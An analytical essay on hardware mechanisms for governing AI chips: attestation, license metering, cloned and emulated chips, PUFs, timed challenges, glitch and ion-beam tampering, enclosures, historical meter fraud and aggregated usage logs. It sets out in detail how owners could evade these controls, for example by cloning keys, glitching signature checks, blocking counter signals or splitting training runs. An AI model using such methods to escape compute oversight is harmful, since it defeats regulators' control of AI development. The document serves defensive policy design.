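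Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier checks. The nonce in the report must match the one sent to the GPU. The certificate must lead back to Nvidia and be neither expired nor revoked. The signature must be valid, and the measurements must match Nvidia's reference values. The result also includes the GPU's model, its identity number, and whether its debugging features are on.

Another check compares the firmware ID in the certificate with the one in the report. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains how similar IDs work on its BlueField-3 network processor. The certificates on that processor contain hashes of the firmware, so a device running altered firmware no longer matches its old certificate.

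An authorizer could use most of this to identify the chip requesting a license. The volume of requests should be manageable, since Nvidia says its remote verification service can handle data centers with thousands of GPUs.

However, none of the listed claims covers how much work the GPU has done. Adding a count would also conflict with the H100's current security settings. With confidential computing fully on, the GPU disables all its performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks. A developer mode turns the counters back on but switches off security protections. A license meter would need counters that keep running in the protected mode and can be read only by trusted firmware.

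An authorizer also needs to check for revoked certificates. Nvidia lets isolated sites verify reports locally, but warns that these sites' information about revocations may be out of date. An online authorizer could query Nvidia's status service directly. The sample query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* omits the nonce and doesn't verify the response, which is fine for a demonstration, but an authorizer that copied it could accept an old response from before the certificate was revoked.

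### Cloned and emulated chips

An owner who extracted a device key could give several chips the same identity or write software that impersonates a chip. Under licensing, he would want permission for more work than the authorizer meant to allow, whereas under reporting he would want to understate the work his chips had done. The same key can therefore be much more useful to him under one system than under the other.

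In Petrie's firmware design, a chip compares the device ID on a license with its own. This check doesn't use the private key, so a stolen key wouldn't help a smuggled chip pass it. The owner would instead have to change the ID stored in each smuggled chip he wanted to run. Ten chips cloned to the same ID would all accept copies of one license. A license for $10^{15}$ cycles would then allow $10^{16}$ in total, while the authorizer would see only one ordinary customer.

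If the authorizer issued licenses on request, the owner of a smuggled chip wouldn't have to alter it. He could take its nonces, sign them with a key stolen from a licensed chip, and load the licenses that came back. But the authorizer would see every request and could limit each identity to the amount of work one chip can do. At two billion cycles a second, that is about 63 licenses of $10^{15}$ cycles a year. The smuggled chip and the licensed chip would then have to share one chip's allowance. To run 10,000 smuggled chips around the clock, the owner would need keys from 10,000 licensed chips, and those licensed chips would have to stand idle.

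Broken chips would be a good source of such keys, since nobody needs their licenses any more. The authorizer would have to find out which chips had failed and revoke their identities. Petrie's variant in which each nonce contains a permanent block ID would also help. If the authorizer knew which block IDs belonged to which chip, it could tell that the nonces came from a smuggled chip, whichever key had signed them.

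A license for a nonexistent chip is useless unless some real chip accepts it. An owner might still emulate a real chip in software to fake its proof of use, for instance by signing a statement that the chip has used license 43 when it has only reached license 40. By repeating this, the owner could build up a reserve of licenses and keep the chip running long after the authorizer refused to renew. The authorizer could limit the reserve to the time the chip had been idle by rejecting claims that it had used licenses faster than was physically possible.

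**Emulation under reporting.** The owner gains much more from emulation if chips only have to report their usage than if they need a license to run. Software could use a chip's extracted key to sign a report that the chip was idle while it worked on a secret training run, and without a license requirement nothing would stop the chip. To hide a whole run on 10,000 chips, the owner would have to extract all 10,000 keys.

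Cloning a chip's key gives the owner less of an advantage under a reporting scheme, unless regulators also check location. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who copies a chip's key into a second chip in another place. The second chip answers the location challenges, so the owner can keep the first one somewhere it isn't allowed.

### Keys made from physical variation

A key burned into fuses stays there when the power is off, so an attacker can take the chip to a laboratory and try to read it. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. Instead, it computes the key when needed from small manufacturing differences that are hard to copy. A common kind uses SRAM cells, each of which tends to start up with the same value, 0 or 1, every time.

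Some cells start up differently from one time to the next, so the chip has to correct errors. If 5% of the bits were wrong at each start, a 256-bit key would come out right only about twice in a million attempts:

$$0.95^{256} \approx 2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

A simple remedy is to use several cells for each bit and take the majority value. The table shows how many of 100,000 chips would get a wrong key if they all restarted, assuming errors are independent.

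| Cells per key bit | Cells that start up wrong | Chips with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | About 5 |
| 25 | 5% | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 restarts of the whole fleet |
| 25 | 15% | About 430 |

Heat and age can raise the error rate. Real products use more efficient correction codes, but a designer still has to allow for the worst conditions a chip will meet during its life. A chip that can't reproduce its key can't request a license, although another restart might fix the problem.

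A PUF also doesn't protect the key after the chip has computed it. An attacker who reads the key then can copy it into software without copying the chip's physical variation. Some PUFs produce responses to many challenges instead of a single key, and an attacker who collects enough responses may be able to predict the rest.

O'Gara and colleagues caution that SRAM PUFs don't protect the rest of the chip against tampering. They are more interested in enclosures that work as PUFs. Opening such an enclosure changes its physical properties, so the chip can no longer derive the key, even if the power was off at the time. However, the enclosure must also let out the heat of an AI chip.

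### Looking for duplicates and pairing components

An authorizer can look for copied keys by searching its records for one chip identity active in two places. If a chip answered a location challenge near London and another near Singapore a second later, somebody must have copied its key. Conflicting cycle totals are another sign of copying. For example, a chip's count of cycles since manufacture can't fall from $5 \times 10^{16}$ on Monday to $4 \times 10^{16}$ on Tuesday.

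A careful owner could avoid these contradictions by sending all messages from one place and having software keep one running total across all the chips with the stolen key. Two clones that each ran for 40% of the day would then look like one chip running for 80%. The search also can't find a clone that never contacts anybody. That includes the ten altered chips sharing numbered licenses, unless the authorizer inspects the data center and challenges all of them together.

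Component pairing makes it harder to transfer a chip's identity to another device by moving the part that stores it. Each component checks the others and works only in combinations the maker approved. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing in response to November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-center AI. The components should check one another's signatures, since an attacker could copy plain identification numbers. Pairing also makes repairs harder, because someone has to authorize each replacement part. It doesn't prevent someone from using a key already extracted from the chip.

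### Challenges that only fast hardware can answer

A timed challenge can expose an emulated chip without relying on a secret key. The verifier sets a calculation that takes the real chip a known time at full speed, and rejects an answer that arrives late. In *SAGE* (2023), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues built such a test for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They wanted to prove that a GPU was running unmodified code even if an attacker controlled the operating system.

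The verifier runs in a protected enclave on the same computer as the GPU. It sends the GPU random challenges, which a test program on the GPU uses to compute a checksum of its own code. The verifier computes the expected checksum independently. The test program keeps all 108 of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors busy and uses all their registers, the small memories closest to the arithmetic units. An attacker who adds instructions therefore either slows the calculation or gets the wrong answer.

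In the main experiment, the GPU took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The limit for an honest answer was 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Ivanov and colleagues then added one useless instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the shortest time they report, 0.4966 seconds, was just over the limit. They estimate a chance of about 0.5% that the test rejects an honest GPU, in which case the verifier repeats it.

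That version lacked self-modifying code, which changes its own instructions as it runs. It is their defense against an attacker who runs an altered program while computing the checksum from a clean copy. Adding it had a cost:

| Version of the test | GPU time | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time for the verifier to compute the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 0.49 s | 99% | 22–102 s |
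| Self-modifying code | 0.13 s | 75% | 10–47 s |
| Self-modifying code with an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 8–39 min |

At 75% of peak speed, the GPU has spare capacity that an attacker might use. The last version closes that gap, but the researchers judge that it takes the verifier too long to be practical. They think Nvidia could do better because it knows the details of its hardware. They also call the chance that the test misses a given memory location negligible, but they calculate it as 0.85%.

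The test would lose its precision if used for licensing, because the time limit leaves a margin of only 2.3 milliseconds and ordinary variation in internet delays could exceed that. An attacker could also pass the challenge to another GPU. Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay to reveal this, but a signal in optical fiber could travel about 230 kilometers and back in 2.3 milliseconds, so a GPU in the next rack could easily respond in time.

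The test also depends on the GPU's hardware and firmware being trustworthy, and the verifier has to know the clock speed. An owner who could secretly run the chip 1% faster would save almost five milliseconds, which is twice the margin. The researchers say they designed the system against remote attackers who could change only software.

However, the test can be much less precise when used to find emulated chips. The verifier's processors needed 44 to 206 times as long as the GPU to compute the same checksum, so software on one ordinary server would fail even with a generous allowance for internet delays. An owner could still split the calculation among many servers or borrow a real GPU. To make borrowing harder, an authorizer could challenge every registered chip at the same time. An owner who claimed 10,000 A100s would then need hardware equal to about 10,000 of them.

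Smuggled chips could stand in for missing ones, and one newer chip might answer challenges meant for several older ones. The test also can't identify a particular chip, since every A100 computes the same answer from the same challenge. An authorizer would need the device key to tell chips apart and could use the timed challenge as evidence that enough of them existed. A server with ordinary processors would take 22 seconds to check each answer, or about 25 days for 100,000 of them. An authorizer with its own GPUs could compute them much faster.

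### When the owner can open the machine

Recent attacks on confidential computing show that secret keys are harder to protect when the attacker has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which targets computers with Intel and AMD processors that use DDR5, the current generation of server memory. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under \$1,000, and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines with trusted status.

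An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that a program is running in a protected area when it isn't. This also affects Nvidia's GPUs, because their confidential computing depends on a processor with similar protections, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys let attackers run AI workloads without those protections. This may be easier when a verifier collects evidence from the processor and the GPU separately and then combines the results, as a service described by Intel does. Unless something ties the two reports to the same machine, an attacker could submit a genuine GPU report with a forged processor report.

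According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. That may be defensible when a customer rents a machine in a guarded data center and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator. Under licensing, however, the data center's owner may be the attacker and can spend weeks with a machine without being questioned.

The published attack took keys from the processors, but not the private key in the GPU's fuses. It would therefore compromise license software in a protected area on the host computer, but not a license request signed inside the GPU. The GPU's memory is also harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the chip. However, Nvidia leaves that memory unencrypted and describes it as secure against "everyday physical attack tools", which is a weak assurance if the owner has a laboratory.

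An attestation service can recognize old firmware, but it can't detect that somebody has copied a key, so an authorizer would have to learn of the theft some other way before it could revoke the chip's identity. The H100's key is burned into fuses, so the chip can't simply replace it after a theft. An owner who extracted the key from his own chip would deserve to lose his licenses, but if an outsider stole it from a cloud company, revoking it would disable an honest company's GPU.

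## Tampering with the meter, and what older meters show

A chip that keeps its device key secret can still sign a false count, because the signature proves only which chip produced the number. An owner who wants to run more computation than the licenses allow can interfere with the counter's input signal, the comparison of the count with the allowance, the clock and supply voltage, or the throttle.

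| Target | What happens if the attack works | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal into the counter | The chip works, but the counter misses some of the work | Short, protected routes; several counters with separate inputs |
| Comparison with the allowance | A false license or an empty allowance passes the check | Many independent checks; glitch detectors |
| Clock or supply voltage | Time runs slow, a save fails, or a circuit makes an error | Several clocks; a filtered power supply; sensors |
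| Throttle | The allowance reaches zero and the chip keeps working | A throttle inside logic that the chip needs |

An attack on the signal is hard to notice because everything after the counter works correctly on a false input. The comparison that checks a signature is a small target, since it ends in a yes or a no however long the signature is, and an attacker only has to change that answer. A glitch, which is a brief voltage disturbance or laser pulse that makes a circuit err, could do this. Petrie and Aarne describe a voltage glitch during the signature check as the most common physical attack on secure boot. An unprotected chip may then start firmware that the manufacturer never signed, without anyone having broken the signature method.

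A glitch is temporary, but an attacker can also change a finished chip permanently with a focused ion beam, a tool that removes or adds material at microscopic scale. According to Petrie, chips made in processes below 7 nanometers have features too small for most common ion beam tools. O'Gara and colleagues warn that ion beams and the electron microscopes used to study chips are getting cheaper. Chip factories need similar equipment to find out why their products fail, so governments could hardly ban it.

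Current AI chips offer little protection against such tampering. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. Nvidia designed those features to separate customers who share a machine in the cloud.

### Comparing several meters

One defense is to count the work more than once and compare the results. This helps only if a mismatch puts the owner at a disadvantage. Suppose two counters should agree and an owner halves the reading on one. If the chip charges his license for the lower reading, the extra counter adds no protection. If it charges the average, he still gets a quarter of his work free. If it charges the higher reading, he gains nothing unless he alters the other counter too.

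Postage meters, which print proof of payment on letters, have a stricter rule. Many keep one register of all the postage they have ever dispensed and another of the remaining credit, and the two must add up to all the credit the owner has ever bought. If they don't, the meter locks, and only inspectors can open it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, describes this rule in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*.

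A licensed chip could apply the same test:

$$\text{work counted so far} + \text{remaining allowance} = \text{total of all licenses loaded}.$$

Checking the sum of the two registers would expose an owner who altered one of the stored numbers, but not one who blocked the signal to the counter, because work recorded in neither register leaves the sum unchanged. To detect a blocked signal, the chip needs counters with separate inputs.

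Counters of different quantities are harder to falsify together, but they also give looser checks. A cycle counter can show that an operation count is too high for the time the chip ran, but not that it is too low, since an idle chip also uses cycles. Heavy memory traffic or a high power reading with almost no recorded arithmetic would be more suspicious.

Any comparison that allows for measurement error lets the owner under-report usage within that margin. If the chip tolerates a 5% difference between the operation count and an estimate from energy use, an owner could hide up to 5% of the chip's work, or about 18 days a year. Two counters of the same clock shouldn't differ at all, so the chip can treat any difference between them as a fault.

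### Many checks and glitch detectors

Petrie extends the principle from counters to whole license checks, using thousands of security blocks. He argues that glitches are unreliable even against one circuit, so an attacker would struggle to make thousands of separate circuits err. How much protection the extra blocks add depends on whether the errors must happen at the same time.

Assume a glitch has a 1% chance of making a block accept a false license, independently of the others. If just five blocks had to fail at the same instant, the chance would be $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. But in Petrie's design a block keeps its allowance until it uses it, so the attacker could leave the successful blocks alone while he tried again on the rest. If each attempt disturbed the whole chip, then after 1,000 attempts the expected number of blocks still locked, out of 10,000, would be

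$$10{,}000 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.4.$$

The number of blocks therefore gives much less protection than the first calculation suggests, unless failed attempts have a cost. Petrie proposes detectors that reset a block's allowance when they notice a glitch. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of triggering the detector in a block that the attacker has already unlocked. The share of blocks unlocked at any time would then settle at about

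$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.5} \approx 2\%,$$

which is useless to him. He also proposes that blocks run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't hit them all at the critical moment. Within a block, duplicate allowance counters would mean that a single edit to the circuit wasn't enough.

Ansari doubts that all this fits into 40,000 transistors per block. He writes that experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against glitches and side channels takes up considerable space and power. The objection seems right about glitch detectors, but it is weaker for side channels because Petrie's main design checks signatures with a public key and has no secret to leak. Even if the protections doubled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%.

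### Enclosures that respond to intrusion

Another approach is to keep the attacker's tools away from the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures with a fine electrical mesh, sensors that measure the enclosure's capacitance and resistance, or a small radio whose signal reflects differently if someone makes a hole. When the readings change, the chip can erase its keys. IBM already sells a security module that does this.

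Erasing a key disables a chip only if the chip needs that key to work. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip checks stored licenses with the authorizer's public key, so it could still use them after losing its own device key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs to start up. The chip could also blow fuses that hold essential settings, or the enclosure could destroy the chip, for instance with a thin layer of material that burns very hot. They note that deleting information is easier than destroying the ability to compute.

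The sensors also have to work when the machine is off, or an attacker could unplug it before tampering. A battery inside the enclosure can power them during storage and shipping. O'Gara and colleagues suggest layering the batteries so that removing an outer one starts a countdown on an inner one, which leaves time for legitimate maintenance. But most research on secure enclosures concerns small, cool devices such as smartcards. An AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which the enclosure must release without giving an attacker a way in.

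False alarms become a serious problem at this scale. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 100 a year. At an assumed price of \$30,000 a chip, a response that destroyed the hardware would cost the owner \$3 million a year. An operator facing these losses would press for less sensitive alarms, and a dishonest one could cause false alarms on purpose to get them. Anderson notes that a thief can defeat a burglar alarm in the same way, by making it seem unreliable.

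The response to tampering should probably depend on how certain the evidence is. A suspected glitch might void the owner's current allowance, which the authorizer can replace. Permanent damage makes sense only when several sensors all indicate that someone has opened the enclosure.

### Why cost per chip matters

Whether anybody can break one chip is a poor measure of security. A useful measure separates the attacker's research cost $R$, which he pays once, from the cost $c$ that he pays again for each of $N$ chips:

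$$\text{total cost} = R + cN.$$

The table compares two attacks on 10,000 chips. The figures are invented, and the research cost is the same in both cases.

| Attack | Research | Cost per chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared firmware | \$20 million | \$10 | \$20.1 million | \$2,010 |
| Physical work on each chip | \$20 million | \$50,000 | \$520 million | \$52,000 |

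A laboratory that had unlocked a single chip would have spent about \$20 million whether or not its method could easily be repeated on others, so a regulator couldn't tell from the demonstration alone how far the attack might spread. If the method worked on every chip with the same firmware, the regulator could lose control of all of them within days. If unlocking each chip cost more than buying a new one, at an assumed price of \$30,000, a smuggler would probably give up.

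A richer attacker might not give up. Petrie wants the defense to withstand a secret project with a budget of \$1 billion, and the physical attack in the table would cost only about half of that. If the attacker's research cost stayed the same, the defense would have to raise the cost per chip to about \$98,000 before attacking 10,000 chips exceeded the budget.

Time also limits tampering. If each chip needed a week at a specialized workstation, an attacker with 50 workstations would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to tamper with 10,000 chips. That is longer than the useful life of an AI chip, which O'Gara and colleagues assume is about three years.

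The attacker also loses chips when an edit goes wrong. Take the attacker from the earlier discussion of security blocks, who needs a quarter of a chip and so has to disable 2,500 blocks. If each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time and one failure ruins the chip, the share of chips that survive is

$$0.999^{2500} \approx 8\%.$$

The attacker would use up about twelve chips for each one he unlocked. If each edit instead had a 99.99% chance of success, 78% of the chips would survive. Petrie's plan to put security transistors right beside working ones therefore depends heavily on how accurate the attacker's tools are, and nobody has published a test of that accuracy on a chip with security blocks.

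O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several chip designs so that one successful attack affects only some of the chips. This helps most against attacks that are cheap to repeat. If the 10,000 chips in the table were split among five designs that each needed separate research, the firmware attack would cost five times as much, or \$100.1 million, while the cost of the physical attack would rise only from \$520 million to \$600 million.

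### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Researchers disagree about how much protection is enough. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it. They call a measure tamper-evident if it can't prevent tampering but lets an inspector notice the tampering quickly and cheaply.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the guarantee-processor idea, calls for a device that even highly sophisticated physical tampering can't bypass without leaving it permanently inoperable. Ansari argues for tamper evidence with inspections, on the grounds that a state's laboratories could edit or probe individual chips but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. For companies and smuggling groups, he would settle for making evasion more expensive than compliance.

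Inspectors wouldn't have to open many chips. If an owner had altered 1,000 of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 29 would have a $1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 95\%$ chance of including at least one altered chip. The sample has to come from all the chips, not just those the owner chooses to show. O'Gara and colleagues also caution that there are limits to how thorough on-site inspections can be.

A mark on a chip doesn't prove that its owner tampered with it. Anderson was an expert witness in British cases about the electronic ankle tags that enforce curfews. Several terrorism suspects' tags broke off, typically after about six months, and the suspects went to prison for tampering. In a later case, Anderson and a colleague wore tags. His broke when he caught it on a radiator, and his colleague's broke after a game of football. The company operating the tags claimed that the material didn't develop fatigue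 fractures, but a laboratory test showed that it did, and the court eventually freed the suspect. Inspectors of AI chips would need to know beforehand, from tests, how heat, vibration and ordinary repairs affect a seal, and an accused owner would need access to the results.

Tamper evidence also cannot reveal an alteration made before the chip leaves the factory, because there is no intact original to compare it with. Ansari regards this kind of supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, since one change to the design could affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of them with that design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the complexity of modern chips hides security features from attackers but also hides an attacker's additions from inspectors.

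Petrie and Aarne draw a distinction that could settle much of the dispute. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have already done, but think that a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets control. The distinction matters because a training run can finish before the next inspection. Ten thousand chips running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and 40% utilization reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in 29 days. An inspector who came every three months might find the broken seals, but by then the owner could have copied the finished model elsewhere.

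On this view, Ansari's standard suits usage reports under a treaty but not an offline license meant to stop stolen chips. CNAS treats tamper-proofing as a later goal that would reduce the need for inspections.

### Prepaid electricity meters

People have long relied on meters in the hands of customers who might cheat. James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents using a counter of the engine's revolutions. The counter was sealed so that tampering would show, and his inspectors read it from time to time to calculate royalties. A revolution counter is similar to a cycle counter because it records that the engine turned but not how hard it was working.

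Prepaid electricity meters are closer to offline licensing. The customer buys a 20-digit token and types it into the meter. The token is an instruction to supply a certain amount of electricity, encrypted with a key unique to that meter. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts off the supply. Anderson helped develop the specification for these tokens for South Africa in the 1990s, and by December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used it.

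The early meters failed in ways that had little to do with the encryption:

- One model gave unlimited credit if someone destroyed the circuitry under the token slot. Customers had learned to imitate lightning damage with live wires.
- Another went to maximum credit when the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. Young people in Soweto caused such drops by throwing steel chains over power lines, and the maker had to withdraw and reprogram 100,000 meters.
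- One model measured credit in money instead of energy, so sales staff could set a tiny price and let it run almost forever.
- Another remembered only the last token it had accepted, so a customer could alternate between two old tokens indefinitely.

The first two meters failed in the customer's favor, but a licensed chip should do the opposite. Nobody had tested the second meter at low voltage because the specification didn't require it. The last flaw shows why Petrie's rule that each license number must be larger than every earlier one is safer than requiring only that it differ from the previous one.

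Criminals also stole the machines that sold tokens and used them to sell tokens themselves. The machines contained the keys, so the thieves didn't have to break the encryption. The utilities responded by giving each machine's security chip a credit balance, which fell with every sale and rose only after the operator had banked the money. Later they moved the keys to central servers. An authorizer that let resellers sign licenses for chips would face the same problem. It could limit the damage by capping how many licenses each reseller could sign before reporting back.

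Some customers wired around the meter. To find them, utilities compare the electricity supplied to about 30 houses with the tokens sold to those houses. The comparison is noisy because customers save up tokens and meter readers sometimes lie. Anderson therefore considers it useful mainly for deciding where to investigate.

**The 2024 rollover.** The token system also had a built-in end date. Each token carries its time of issue as a 24-bit count of minutes since the start of 1993, and the meter uses that count to reject old tokens. The count runs out after

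$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216 \text{ minutes} \approx 31.9 \text{ years},$$

on November 24, 2024. After that it starts again from zero, and a meter that still remembers the large old numbers takes new tokens for old ones. To prevent this, utilities had to give every customer a special token that changed the meter's key and reset its record. Anderson predicted in 2020 that this would cost hundreds of millions. He expected one benefit, which was that the new keys would finally make the remaining stolen vending machines useless.

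The designers had considered a longer count, but a 20-digit token had room for only 66 bits. License files for AI chips have no such limit, so their numbers can easily be long enough. Replacing keys is harder. The electricity meters could accept a new key through the keypad used for ordinary tokens, but a security block with the authorizer's public key wired into it can't accept a new one.

### Taximeters, tachographs and postage

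A taxi driver benefits when his meter reads too high, because the passenger pays. Defenses that round usage up, such as recording an hour of chip use in advance, rely on the owner losing from overcounting. A cloud company that billed its customers from the same meter might gain from it.

In Europe, a tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's working hours, so drivers who want to go faster or work longer have a reason to make it under-record. Anderson reports a survey of 1,060 convictions from when tachographs still recorded on paper charts.

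| Method | Share of convictions |
|---|---|
| Exploiting procedures without tampering | About 70% |
| Interfering with the power, signal, cables or seals | About 20% |
| Altering the instrument itself | About 6% |
| Sophisticated electronic devices | Under 1% |

These shares describe only the offenders who were caught. Anderson says investigators believed the electronic devices were much more common than the convictions suggested, because they were very hard to find. The paper instruments also had no cryptography, so the survey can't show how well cryptography would have resisted attack.

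In a typical procedural tachograph fraud, two truck drivers set out from opposite ends of a long route, met in the middle and exchanged trucks. Each drove home with a fresh chart and could claim to have spent the night at the meeting point. The tachographs were accurate, but no single chart showed a driver's whole day. Accurate counts from AI chips could mislead in a similar way if a developer split one training run among several companies.

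Tachographs show that encrypting a meter's signal does not protect it from false input at the sensor. On older electronic tachographs, drivers could loosen the sensor on the gearbox so that it stopped sending pulses, or fit a remote-controlled device to the cable that removed some of them. The European Union then required digital tachographs to encrypt the pulses between the sensor and the recorder. Sellers of cheating devices responded with a box that imitated a gearbox. The driver put the genuine sensor inside the box, and the sensor encrypted false pulses. For vehicles registered from 2012, the rules required an additional motion sensor so that separate inputs could be compared.

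Other frauds exploited the way the system handled faults. A driver whose smartcard had failed could legally drive for 15 days while waiting for a replacement, and drivers could destroy a card by connecting it to the truck's electricity supply. Prosecutors found an occasional failure hard to challenge because static electricity ruins perhaps 1% of cards a year. Someone with the type of card that mechanics use to set up tachographs could also erase evidence by winding back the clock, which made some entries unreadable. A licensed chip would need careful limits on repair modes and on who can reset a meter.

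One manufacturer tried to stop drivers from removing the tachograph's fuse by putting the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse. Many drivers removed the fuse anyway, giving up the anti-lock brakes to get home sooner. Petrie's security blocks also tie the meter to something the owner values. To work, the blocks have to control logic that the forbidden computation needs, rather than a feature that a determined owner could do without.

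Anderson concludes that digital tachographs were no improvement on paper ones, and that trucking needed more enforcement instead. In March 2018, Britain began allowing officers to issue roadside fines for past offenses visible in a driver's records, and the number of fines rose nearly tenfold.

He judges digital postage meters a success. The main problem had been large mailing companies that bribed postal workers to let truckloads of unpaid mail into the system. The new meters print a machine-readable mark with the date and the meter's number and running totals, which the postal service can check on samples of mail. Every letter has to pass through the postal service, an advantage that truck inspectors lack. The authorizer of an AI chip is more like the truck inspector, because it sees the licenses but not the work.

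### Nvidia's mining limiter

A closer precedent for AI chips is the limiter that Nvidia added to some of its gaming cards in 2021. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't get them, so Nvidia designed its software and firmware to detect mining and roughly halve the card's speed. Within weeks of releasing the first limited card, Nvidia published a test driver that accidentally removed the limit from that model. Mining programs later recovered part of the lost speed on other cards, and in 2022 they recovered nearly all of it.

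Recognizing mining is harder than counting cycles, but the limiter faced ordinary commercial opponents rather than a state. When it was accidentally removed, a flawed official release freed every chip able to install it. Miners could also restore the speed with software, without opening a card. Once someone had written that software, anyone could download it, so unlocking another card cost almost nothing.

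## Combining reports from many chips into one account

Even an untampered meter counts only one chip's work, and a large training run may use tens of thousands of chips. To measure their combined work, a regulator could collect usage reports, which are signed statements from each chip of how much work it did in a period. No regulator has such a system, so the volumes below are estimates for a possible design.

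### A day's reports from 100,000 chips

A usage report can be short:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | 16 | Links the report to a chip in the registry |
| Sequence number | 8 | Rises by one with each report |
| Start and end of the period | 16 | Places the work in time |
| Running totals of six quantities | 72 | Cycles, operations, memory transfers and so on since manufacture |
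| Firmware version | 8 | Identifies the rules the chip used for counting |
| Latest nonce from the collector | 16 | Shows that the report is recent |
| Signature | 64 | Proves which chip's device key signed the report |

If every chip reports once an hour, 100,000 chips send 2.4 million reports a day. At 200 bytes each, the reports total 480 megabytes a day, or about 175 gigabytes a year. A record of every operation would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing the kernels (small programs sent to a GPU) that a chip runs takes about 10 kilobytes per chip per second. For 100,000 chips, that comes to 86 terabytes a day.

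The collector's server would process the reports in five steps:

1. It receives them over the network or, from an isolated site, on a storage device.
2. It looks up each chip's public key in the registry and checks the signature. If one processor core checks 10,000 signatures a second, a day's reports take four minutes.
3. It sorts the reports by device ID and sequence number and looks for gaps and duplicates.
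4. It subtracts each chip's total at the start of the day from its total at the end, then adds up the differences.
5. It enters the reports in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The running totals still count the work covered by a lost report. Suppose hourly reports 41 and 43 arrive from one chip with totals of 901.4 and 904.2, in units of $10^{18}$ FLOP, but report 42 is lost. The chip must have done 2.8 units of work in the two hours after report 41. If each report contained only one hour's work, the collector wouldn't know how much the chip did in the missing hour. Running totals don't help when the latest reports are missing, because there is no later total to subtract from. The collector therefore needs a deadline after which it treats a missing report as a problem.

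Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so two identical copies of a report are harmless. Two different reports with the same device ID, the same sequence number and valid signatures are much more serious, because either two devices have the same key or somebody has restored an old state on the chip.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An owner, or a dishonest official, might later want to change a report. A Merkle tree guards against this by reducing any number of reports to one short hash. Take four reports, A to D. The server hashes each report, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root:

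$$h_{AB} = H(h_A, h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C, h_D), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{AB}, h_{CD}).$$

To prove that report C is in the tree, the log's keeper supplies $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$. An inspector who has the root and report C can hash C, combine the result with $h_D$, combine that with $h_{AB}$, and check that the final hash matches the root. For a day's 2.4 million reports, the proof needs 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes.

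Each point in the tree can also include the sum of the counts beneath it. If the four chips did 3, 5, 2 and 6 units of work, the two middle points each contain 8, and the root contains 16. The inspector can then check that C's count was included in the total as well as in the log.

An append-only log links one day to the next, so that its keeper can add entries but can't change old ones without detection. A simple version hashes each day's root together with the previous day's log value:

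$$L_{\text{today}} = H(L_{\text{yesterday}}, \text{root}_{\text{today}}).$$

If somebody altered one of Monday's reports on Friday, Monday's log value and every later value would change. Anyone who had written down Wednesday's 32-byte value would find that it no longer matched. Larger logs use a single growing tree, which makes it quicker to prove that a new version extends an old one. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The keeper could still show different logs to different inspectors, so the inspectors need to compare the values they receive.

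With a log like this, an owner could publish only the daily value and keep the reports private until someone had a reason to examine them. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing detailed records locally, like an aircraft's black box, or giving regulators access after a delay, so that developers worry less about leaking current secrets. The published value would stop the owner from rewriting the records in the meantime, but it wouldn't correct a false count or reveal a chip that never reported.

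### From chips to owners to models

The same reports can support three totals, which need different supporting records:

| Total | What it requires besides the reports |
|---|---|
| Work done by one chip | The chip's public key |
| Work done by all of an owner's chips | A complete list of those chips |
| Work that went into one model | A record of which chips' results reached the model |

Applying a law with a training-compute threshold requires the total for a model, which is the hardest total to get. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each and 40% utilization, 100,000 chips do $10^{26}$ FLOP in 29 days. That could be one training run, a hundred runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP each, or a month of serving users. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer with its own data center that claims 80% of its computing served users and 20% was training, when all of it went into one training run. The developer's reported total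 for its chips would be correct, but its reported total for the model would be a fifth of the true figure.

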